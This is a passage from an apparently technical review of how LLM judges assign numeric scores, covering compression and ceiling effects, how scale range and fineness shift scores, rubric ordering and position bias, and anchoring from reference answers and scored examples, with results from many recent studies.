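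Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every score to test how much of the error was a uniform shift. The share of Gemini's scores that matched the reference exactly rose from 29.8% to 59.6%, and Luna's rose from 14.1% to 46.8%. The two raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. The correction made the judges look much more accurate but didn't restore the gaps between good and bad essays, because adding a constant leaves the slope unchanged, apart from the effect of scores already at the limit.

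The raters had learned what to expect from students in grades 8 to 12, but the judges were given only the written criteria, which described level 5 as "native-like facility". By that standard, an essay that is good for a learner may deserve a 2 or a 3. This could explain much of the judges' harshness, though no experiment has tested it. It can't be the whole explanation, because Decider was given the same criteria and came much closer to the raters. The version of Decider that rounds an expected score matched the reference 51.0% of the time without any correction. Rao and Callison-Burch do not settle the reason.

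### A ceiling for some judges but not others

Some judges instead give mostly scores near the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to rate solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, gave most solutions a score near 10, while two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over much of the scale.

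The quality of the solutions can't explain this ceiling effect. All four judges used the same prompt and rated the same solutions, and five of the nine model-written solutions to each problem were wrong. Under the rubric, a 10 meant a completely correct and rigorous solution, and a 3 or 4 meant one with significant errors. Both Qwen3 judges still rated 53% of the wrong solutions above the average score for the same problem.

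The ceiling seems to have made it harder to pick out the best solution. The top-scoring solution was correct 61% to 63% of the time with the Qwen3 judges and 67% to 72% with the GPT-OSS judges. The larger Qwen3 model was the best of the four at getting the correct solutions into the top five, so its scores still contained useful information. However, the researchers called each judge 64 times per solution, and averaging that many scores can separate solutions that usually receive a 10 from those that always do. A training run that calls the judge once per rollout would produce far more ties.

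The same weakness, a low slope, can therefore produce either central tendency or ceiling effects, depending on the value of $c$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models learned from people's preferences during training to avoid extremes, but Luna's many 1s and the Qwen3 judges' many 10s count against a general aversion. Scores also depend on which model is judging. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, and the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points.

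The size of the error also depends on the task. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same description of an "engaging" reply for two collections of chatbot dialogue. On a three-level scale, Jev and the three language models scored replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low in one collection, but at most 0.31 levels too low in the other. Human raters had given the top level much more often in the first collection.

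The quality of the outputs being scored determines which part of the line a test can show. A judge with $c = 50$ will overrate a batch of poor outputs and underrate a batch of excellent ones, so testing it on only one of these batches would make it look uniformly lenient or harsh. Scores can also pile up at the maximum without any compression if most outputs meet the rubric's description of the top level, which becomes more likely as a policy improves.

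### Why a high correlation can mislead

Developers often validate a judge by its correlation with human scores, but a judge can compress its scores without lowering that correlation. For example, multiplying every score by 0.3 and adding 60 leaves the correlation unchanged. Rank correlation is even less sensitive, since it stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. In Sunkavalli's test, all 12 models had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, despite the gap of 219 points.

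In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. They combined the answers to ten survey questions into one score per comment, separately for the models and for human raters. The two sets of scores ranked the comments similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. But the models agreed that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide only at a much higher level of hatefulness than human raters did.

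Correlation also depends on how varied the outputs are. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2+10^2}} \approx 0.89$$

For outputs whose quality has a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same judge has a correlation of 0.37. It would correctly order two outputs that differ by 4 points only about 61% of the time. Most of the high correlation came from distinguishing terrible work from excellent work. Compression makes close comparisons even harder because it shrinks real differences relative to random error and makes them more likely to disappear in rounding.

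In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, where the slope was just 0.18. About 81% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts, such as some prompts receiving worse responses overall. A judge can match those differences without reliably picking the best response to a given prompt, and training algorithms that compare rollouts for one task depend on comparisons within a prompt.

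GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of same-prompt pairs. Choosing the highest-scored response achieved just 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. The slope of 0.18 probably exaggerates the compression, because errors in the reference scores make up a larger share of the variance among similar responses. There is also no human slope for comparison.

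GPT-5 could detect differences between responses it had scored equally. When Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. For pairs with tied scores where the reference preferred one response, GPT-5's direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate.

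## How the range and fineness of the scale change the score

When a judge gives too many outputs the same score, a developer may want to try a different scale. Scales differ in range (where they start and end) and fineness (how many values they allow). Both affect the scores, even after the training code converts the scores to a common unit. Researchers disagree about which scale is best, largely because they measured different things.

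Range and fineness often change together. Replacing a whole-number scale from 1 to 5 with one from 1 to 100 widens the range and adds 95 values. To separate the two, a researcher can allow half points between 1 and 5, which changes only the fineness, or replace a scale from 1 to 7 with one from −3 to 3, which changes the range but keeps seven whole numbers.

### Testing whether rescaling works

The usual way to put scores from different scales on a common footing is to measure how far each score lies between the minimum and the maximum:

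$$s_{\text{rescaled}} = 100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Linear rescaling to a range of 0 to 100 turns a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 into 75, and an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 into 80. This makes the two scales interchangeable only if the judge places the same work at the same relative position on both.

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* named the problem "score range bias" in 2025. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen ranges. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks, covering maths, science, coding, chatbot requests and instruction following, then scored every answer once on each range. Its instructions were to consider correctness, completeness and quality and to return one number between the stated limits. They didn't describe what any score meant or forbid decimals, so the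 experiment controlled the range much more tightly than the fineness of the scale.

The table compares each range with 0 to 5. The middle column is the sum of the counts that Kim and colleagues give for the six benchmarks, and the last column shows the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chatbot prompts.

| Range | Answers that moved by more than 10 points | Average on Arena-Hard |
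|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (reference) | 97.4 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 94.9 |
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% | 94.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 93.9 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 94.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 88.3 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 97.6 |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% | 98.0 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 89.9 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% | 94.9 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% | 94.5 |

The prompts for the twelve alternative scales differed from the 0-to-5 prompt only in the two numbers that set the range. Across all twelve, 14.2% of the scores differed from the 0-to-5 score by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

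Some of this movement may be noise. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but they don't report how often repeating a judgment on the same scale would change the score by 10 points. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does include such a control. It reverses which end of the scale means "good" and compares the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between repeated judgments. The reference scale is also coarse, so if the judge switches between a 4 and a 5, the rescaled score changes by 20 points.

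Noise can't easily explain the results for the oddest ranges, though. The ranges from 0 to 10, 50, 100 and 1000 each moved about 10% of the answers, while the range from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 24%. That range also lowered the average score on all six benchmarks, and random variation would not push every average in the same direction.

The results were nearly identical for the 0 to 10 and 0 to 1000 scales, which suggests that offering the judge many more values has little effect by itself. This fits the earlier finding that judges use a few values often and leave most of the others unused.

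Kim and colleagues then added two benchmarks of open-ended requests and writing, for a total of eight. An average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the four benchmarks that call for more judgment, compared with 11.8% on the four with checkable answers. Subjectivity isn't the whole explanation, because Arena-Hard, which is in the first group, moved less (9.9%) than three of the four checkable benchmarks. The most sensitive benchmark was IFEval (26.0%), which tests explicit instructions. An answer can follow some instructions and break others, so the judge has to decide how much partial credit to give. The researchers suggest that combining several criteria makes a judge more sensitive to the scale, which would apply to most research summaries too.

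### Where the maximum falls

To find out which property of a range causes the trouble, Kim and colleagues moved its limits in small steps. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers. The formula converts this to

$$100 \times \frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} = 80$$

On the scale from 0 to 5, the same judge gave 78.9% of the same answers the maximum, which always converts to 100. Many answers therefore lost a fifth of their score because the judge gave them 7.0 instead of 7.2.

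| Range | Most common score | Share of answers | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 |

The range from 6.0 to 7.0 is just as narrow, and the judge usually gave a 7.0 there too, but on this range 7.0 is the maximum. On average, 16.0% of scores on 6.0 to 7.0 differed by more than 10 points from those on 0 to 100, compared with 81.5% on 6.2 to 7.2. The figure for 3.7 to 4.7 was 59.2%, but it is less reliable because a 4.6 is exactly 10 points below the maximum, right at the threshold.

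A preference for round numbers would explain the 7.0s but not the 4.6s. It would also predict many 4.0s on the range from 3.33 to 4.07, where the most common score was 4.07. Kim and colleagues conclude that problems arise when a score the judge tends to give is somewhat below the maximum, but they do not settle why it favors those scores.

The width of the range determines how much such a mismatch costs. If the judge stops short of the maximum by $\delta$, the rescaled score falls by

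$$\frac{100\,\delta}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

When scores are converted to a 100-point scale, stopping 0.2 short lowers the result by 20 points if the original range is one unit wide, 4 points if it is 0 to 5, and 0.2 points if it is 0 to 100. When the researchers kept the minimum at 0.74 and raised the maximum from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 16.0% to 9.6%.

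Developers are unlikely to choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, so these results are best read as a stress test. But the popular scale from 0 to 1 is just as narrow. A judge that gives excellent work 0.95 on that scale takes off 5 points out of 100. Across the six benchmarks, average scores were 0.5 to 4.4 points lower on the 0 to 1 scale than on the 0 to 5 scale.

The language of the prompt also affects how much scores move. When Kim and colleagues translated the judge's instructions into Korean but left the answers in English, the share of Arena-Hard scores that moved by more than 10 points on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

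### Stating what earns the maximum

The researchers tried two fixes. One prompt listed the permitted scores, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a "fully correct, perfect answer", the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and an intermediate score to partly correct answers. The table shows the share of scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale that differed from those on the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 points.

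| Benchmark | Range only | With a list of scores | With the maximum explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (chatbot prompts) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining the maximum score nearly solved the problem for maths but not for chatbot prompts, probably because a judge can tell when a maths answer is fully correct, while almost any reply to an open-ended request could be improved. For a research summary, a developer would probably have to describe the top score in more detail than "perfect".

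One drawback of the repair, which the table doesn't show, is that moving more answers to the top of the scale leaves more of them tied there. The repair counts as a success when the scores match those on the 0 to 5 scale, where nearly four out of five answers received the maximum. On the maths problems, 95.4% of the answers received the maximum when the prompt explained it, though those scores may be right if the answers were correct.

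### Some judges are far more sensitive than others

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison between 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48 with seventeen judges, using GPT-5-mini's answers to 568 science and maths questions. Because these questions have known answers, the researchers could also measure how well each judge separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. A selection of the judges shows the spread:

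| Judge | AUROC | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Average movement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 6.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 51.1% | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0% | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 56.5 |

Stronger judges were generally steadier, but larger ones were not always. Among three Qwen3 models, the smallest model's scores moved least (15.7%) and the largest model's moved most (21.0%). A judge that recognises correct answers can also give unsteady scores. Llama-3.1-70B had an AUROC close to that of much steadier judges, yet its scores moved by 41 points on average when the range changed.

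Changing the range affected models' scores more than their ranking. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score answers from eight models on six of the ranges. On Arena-Hard, the range from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average score by 9.8 points, but the eight models finished in the same order on every range. Their order on the maths problems did not change with the range either. This is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which model is best overall, but it is weak evidence about how two answers to the same question would compare. Each average covers 500 prompts, and the averages can stay in order while many individual comparisons reverse. The absolute scores are also somewhat uncertain, since the paper reports an average of 86.5 for GPT-5-mini's maths answers on the 0 to 5 range in one experiment and 97.8 in another without explaining the difference.

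### The meaning of zero

A number can also have a meaning that conflicts with its place on the scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. They used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three prompts of different lengths, and converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 scale. They compared the scores with the average rating from 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

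The scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 both have seven whole numbers, so any difference between their results must come from the range. The range made almost no difference for sentiment, where the average absolute bias was 0.08 points on both scales. For toxicity, it was 0.13 points on the 1 to 7 scale but 0.31 on the −3 to 3 scale, where the judges rated the sentences as more toxic than people did.

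Vaugrante and Hagendorff think that the judges took 0 to mean "neutral". That is correct for sentiment, which runs from negative through neutral to positive. Toxicity has no negative side, so a harmless sentence should get the lowest score, −3. A judge that gives it a 0 has rated it moderately toxic, the equivalent of a 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that described each score reduced the error, as one would expect if the judges had misread the scale.

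In the most extreme case, changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by 0.93 points, about 15% of the range. Typical effects were much smaller. With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, two toxicity judges that differed only in their scale had average scores 0.07 points apart. The judges scored short sentences with fairly obvious sentiment or toxicity, so the differences could well be larger for longer and more complex work.

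Kim and colleagues saw no comparable problem with the −5 to 5 scale, although its midpoint is also 0. GPT-5-mini's answers were mostly good, so few deserved scores near 0, where a misreading would have mattered.

### Two studies that disagree about 0 to 10

A stable score can still be inaccurate, so other researchers have compared scales by how well the judge agrees with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six model judges and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, chatbot replies and summaries. Both the models and the students could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment isolates the effect of range.

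The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Roughly, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The rater term grows when one rater scores everything higher than another. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a judge copies them exactly but adds 20 points to each. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.67.

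Li and colleagues averaged the scores of the six judges and compared them with the averages of the twelve people:

| Scale | ICC | Average difference, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was best on 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10. The gap between 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 is small for a test with 150 items. The weakness of 0 to 10 is more convincing because it recurred on five of the six benchmarks and for five of the six judges. On the sixth benchmark, chatbot replies, 0 to 10 did best. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale, since the ICC on 0 to 5 ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

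Stureborg and colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite. They asked GPT-4 to score news summaries on scales of different fineness and compared its scores with expert ratings. In the second row of the table, the judge could use thirds of a point.

| Scale | Permitted values | Kendall's tau, single score | Kendall's tau, average of ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
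| 1 to 5 in thirds | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With single scores, the 1 to 10 scale did best and the 1 to 5 scale did worst. Most of the difference seems to come from fineness, because allowing thirds of a point raised tau from 0.339 to 0.413 without changing the range. The best scale also depended on the quality being judged. Scores from 1 to 100 agreed best with the experts on coherence (0.463), but on relevance they did much worse than scores from 1 to 10 (0.339 against 0.462).

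The conflict with Li and colleagues arises partly because the studies use different measures. In its basic form, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, and ties count toward neither. If a coarse scale orders 50 of 100 pairs correctly, gets 10 wrong and ties 40, tau is 0.40. If a finer scale breaks those ties and gets 30 of them right and 10 wrong, tau rises to 0.60. Consistent harshness doesn't lower a judge's tau, but it does lower the ICC.

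The experiments also differed in how fine their scores were. Stureborg and colleagues' judge had to choose a whole number, so the 1-to-5 scale forced many summaries into the same score. Li and colleagues allowed fractions and averaged six judges, so their 0-to-5 scale could record small differences. The last column of Stureborg and colleagues' table supports this explanation. Averaging ten scores, which also produces fractions, moved the 1-to-5 scale from behind to slightly ahead. A short range may therefore be harmless, or even a little better, as long as scores can fall between whole numbers.

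The two studies also differed in their human ratings. Stureborg and colleagues compared every scale with the same expert ratings, made on a 1 to 5 scale, while Li and colleagues had their raters score the items again on each scale. Those raters were less consistent on 0 to 10. Among the six men, the reliability of the average rating was 0.836, compared with 0.904 on 0 to 5 and 0.898 on 0 to 100. Some of the poor result for 0 to 10 may therefore reflect how these particular people used the scale, which would not affect a judge's rewards.

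The choice of task probably matters less than it first appears. One of Li and colleagues' six benchmarks was SummEval, the collection of summaries that Stureborg and colleagues used, and the ICC there was still higher on the 0 to 5 scale (0.582) than on the 0 to 10 scale (0.463). However, Li and colleagues used only 25 summaries and different judges, so this comparison is inconclusive.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found smaller errors on finer scales. The average error was 0.51 points on 1 to 7, 0.44 on 0 to 1 and 0.43 on 0 to 100. Some of this improvement comes from less rounding, because the human averages were fractions and even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would miss them by about 0.25 points on average. The best judge also changed with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on both seven-point scales, but came between eighth and tenth on 0 to 100.

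### Choosing a scale for a reward

The evidence rules out some choices of scale but doesn't show which scale is best. The maximum should be a number that the judge readily gives, such as 5, 10 or 100, and the prompt should explain what a response must do to get it. Negative numbers are risky for a quality that has no negative side. If the judge prints a single whole number, five values are probably too few, but there is little evidence that 100 are better than ten. Scores from different scales shouldn't be averaged together or compared, even after rescaling.

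Agreeing with people is also a different aim from separating similar rollouts. Suppose four research summaries deserve 78, 82, 85 and 88 out of 100. A judge that uses whole numbers from 0 to 5 gives all four a 4, which converts to 80. Its average error is only about 4 points, but its scores don't separate the summaries. Another judge gives them 58, 62, 65 and 68. These scores are all 20 points too low, so its ICC would be much worse, but the order and gaps are right.

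Most of the tests above can't show which scale is better at separating rollouts of the same task. Li and colleagues' items came from six very different tasks, and Kim and colleagues' AUROC pools the answers to hundreds of questions, so both measures depend heavily on differences that would never occur between rollouts of one task. The most direct evidence is the earlier result from Wang, Zhang and Choi, in which GPT-4o's most probable scores for two responses to the same prompt tied at least as often on a 99-point scale as on a 9-point one. To choose between two scales, a developer could have the intended judge score several rollouts of each task on both, count the ties, and check the order of the remaining pairs against expert preferences.

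## How rubric layout and scored examples shift the score

A scoring prompt contains numbers and lists besides the limits of the scale. The rubric for a research summary might describe five levels, from 1 ("misses the main studies") to 5 ("covers the main studies and weighs them correctly"). Each level has a label, such as a digit or letter, and a place in the list. The prompt may also include a reference answer marked as worth 5 points, or worked examples with their scores. Reordering or relabelling the levels doesn't change what the rubric means, so it shouldn't change the scores. Developers add examples, however, to influence the scores.

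### Reordered and relabelled levels

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) measured how much rubric layout affects scores. (They are not the Li and colleagues who compared grading scales.) Their baseline prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5 and asked for written feedback, then a whole-number score. The altered prompts either listed the levels from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. Five judges scored responses from four benchmarks at temperature zero. The table shows how many scores changed on the largest benchmark, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses).

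| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most of these changes were small. Reversing the list moved GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, or about 1.2 points counting only the scores that changed. The distribution of scores stayed similar for every judge except Qwen3-8B, so the increases and decreases must have largely cancelled out.

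Random noise would produce the same pattern, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove that noise. Lail and Markham (2026) found in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* that averaging eight calls at temperature zero raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which could not happen if all eight calls gave the same score. Li and colleagues compared each altered prompt with a single baseline run, so some of the changes in the table would probably have occurred if they had just rerun the baseline.

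Some layouts slightly improved agreement with people. Two of the benchmarks, BiGGen Bench and FLASK, have human ratings, which gives ten combinations of judge and benchmark. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings in eight of the ten, with the largest gain from 0.507 to 0.538. Letters raised it in five, and Roman numerals and random order each raised it in three.

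Li and colleagues recommend unconventional but orderly layouts, such as a reversed list, and advise against random order. The evidence is weak. The differences are small and are reported without confidence intervals. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o agreed best with people when the order was random (0.595, compared with 0.567 for the usual order).

Labels may matter more when judges rate an undesirable quality. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a blog post from the Collective Intelligence Project, Padolsey reports that the same item got an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a scale from A to E. On the letter scale, A meant the most sexism, although an A is usually a good grade and comes first in the alphabet, so the comparison changed more than the type of label. Padolsey also does not say how many judgments the averages cover.

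### Judges that favour a place in the list

Choosing a level from a rubric is like answering a multiple-choice question, where language models are known to favour certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether judges do the same with rubrics. This is hard to test because a judge may often pick the fourth level based on its assessment of the work, not the level's position.

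The researchers separated the two by having each judge score every item ten times, with the levels in a different order each time. Five orders were rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 (such as 2-3-4-5-1), and five were rotations of the reversed list. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that gives an item a 4 wherever the 4 appears will choose each position 20% of the time. The table shows how often six open judges chose the first and last positions when they rated news summaries.

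| Judge | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On all four datasets, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. If a rubric lists the levels from 1 to 5, these biases should lower GPT-OSS-20B's scores and raise Gemma-3-27B's. Reversing the list should do the opposite, so no single order can be right for every judge.

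Changing the number of levels doesn't remove the bias. Xu and colleagues also tried rubrics with two, three and nine levels. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine, so a yes-or-no rubric doesn't avoid the problem. Raising the temperature barely changed the bias.

Averaging scores over several orders cancels a preference for a position. The average from ten orders was compared with the average from ten runs in the usual order, using human ratings of summaries and stories. Averaging over orders gave a significantly higher correlation with the human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and a significantly lower one in none. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten.

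Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to removing position bias, since both averages use ten scores. But at their default temperature of zero, ten runs of one prompt almost always give the same whole number, while ten different orders can give a mix of 3s and 4s. Part of the gain may therefore come from fractional averages, as with expected scores. Removing position bias probably helped too, because the judges with the strongest bias generally gained the most.

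In sets of four responses to the same prompt, replacing the scores from the usual order with averages over ten orders changed the top-scoring response for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. The top response still changed for 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position, so position bias can't explain most of those changes. Ties are a likelier cause, because several responses often share first place when scores are whole numbers.

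### The order of the criteria

Some prompts have the judge score several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of the criteria and found in 58 of 60 tests that a criterion's score depended on its position in the list. On a 5-point scale, a criterion's average score usually differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between its highest- and lowest-scoring positions. The largest difference was 0.80 points, when Qwen3.5-9B rated summaries.

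The mere presence of other criteria can also change a score. In one of Padolsey's examples, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, but 4 out of 5 when it scored other criteria in the same reply.

A developer can avoid both effects by scoring each criterion in a separate judge call, though this costs more. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that does this. The software also shuffles the levels by default and gives each level a fixed numeric value, so a level is worth the same wherever it appears.

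The effect of shuffling depended on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had three models label 80 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria. Turning off shuffling lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.4 points for Gemini-3-Flash, but raised it by 4.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences could be noise.

### A reference answer with a score attached

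A reference answer shows the judge what a response of a certain quality looks like. When Li and colleagues added one marked as worth 5 points to their baseline prompt, 35% to 49% of scores changed, usually more than when they reordered or relabelled the levels. The changes were also larger, averaging about two points among the Qwen3-32B scores that changed on BiGGen Bench.

The new prompt added both a good reference answer and its score of 5 to the baseline, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the score. The answer is useful even without the score because the judge can check a response against it. A third prompt with the same answer but no score would separate the two effects.

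References with lower scores give better evidence of anchoring. Li and colleagues had one model write answers that matched the descriptions of levels 1 to 4, and another model check that they did. When the prompt included one of these answers as a reference, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give other responses scores close to the reference's. The researchers show this in charts of the score distributions and don't report an average shift, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

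A reference with a score of 5 did not have the same effect on the distribution, and its agreement with human ratings was among the best on both benchmarks. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using only references with full marks. The advice is reasonable, but they measured agreement by rank correlation, which a uniform shift in scores doesn't change.

### Worked examples with scores

A scored example in the prompt can affect the score a judge gives, even though the example is a different piece of work from the one being judged. Li and colleagues began their research after they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant, and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. Kapetanovic and colleagues instead put earlier scores for the same work in their prompts.

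Zhao and colleagues showed a similar problem in GPT-3 in 2021, before language-model judges were common. The model tended to classify text under whichever label was most common among the examples in its prompt (recounted in Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*). With this majority-label bias, if three of four examples are labeled "positive", the model will answer "positive" too often. Recency bias is a similar tendency to repeat the label of the last example.

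Both biases also affect numeric essay scores. *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) varied the choice and order of the scored essays in the prompt and found both biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with stronger effects in GPT-3.5. With well-chosen examples, some versions of GPT-3.5 scored essays more accurately than some versions of GPT-4.

In the most controlled recent experiment, Ahmad and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos based on whether they matched the correct answers. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. The last row shows how many answers human annotators accepted, with a language model settling their disagreements.

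| Examples in the prompt | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When shown three accepted examples, the judge accepted far too many answers. On NExT-QA, it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. Three rejected examples did not cause a comparable shift toward rejection. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward accepting, so accepted examples led it to accept many borderline answers, while rejected examples only offset its existing bias. They did not record the token probabilities needed to test this.

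The result depends on one set of examples for each imbalance. The set with three accepted examples also had a different mix of question types, so something else about those four examples might have contributed. A test with single examples showed an effect in the same direction, with the judge accepting 5 to 7 percentage points more answers when its example was an accepted one. However, the model that wrote the answers had also seen the example, so the answers themselves may have differed.

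There is little evidence from recent numeric judges. Lail and Markham added scored examples to the prompt of GPT-5.4, which rated responses from 1 to 10. In each of about 1,700 test cases, the judge rated four responses to one question and was counted as correct if the best response alone got the highest score. Without an example, it was correct 71.7% of the time.

| Example shown to the judge | Accuracy with one call |
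|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A good response | 72.4% |
| A bad response | 73.8% |
| A response from a different kind of task | 72.4% |

These gains are about as large as the statistical uncertainty in each figure, roughly 2 percentage points. When the researchers averaged eight calls, the examples made almost no difference. Accuracy was 81.7% with a bad response as the example and 81.5% with no example.

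The experiment also does not show whether the examples anchored the scores. The judge saw the same example for all four responses to a question, so its accuracy would rarely have changed if the example had raised or lowered all four scores equally.

### Calibration or anchoring

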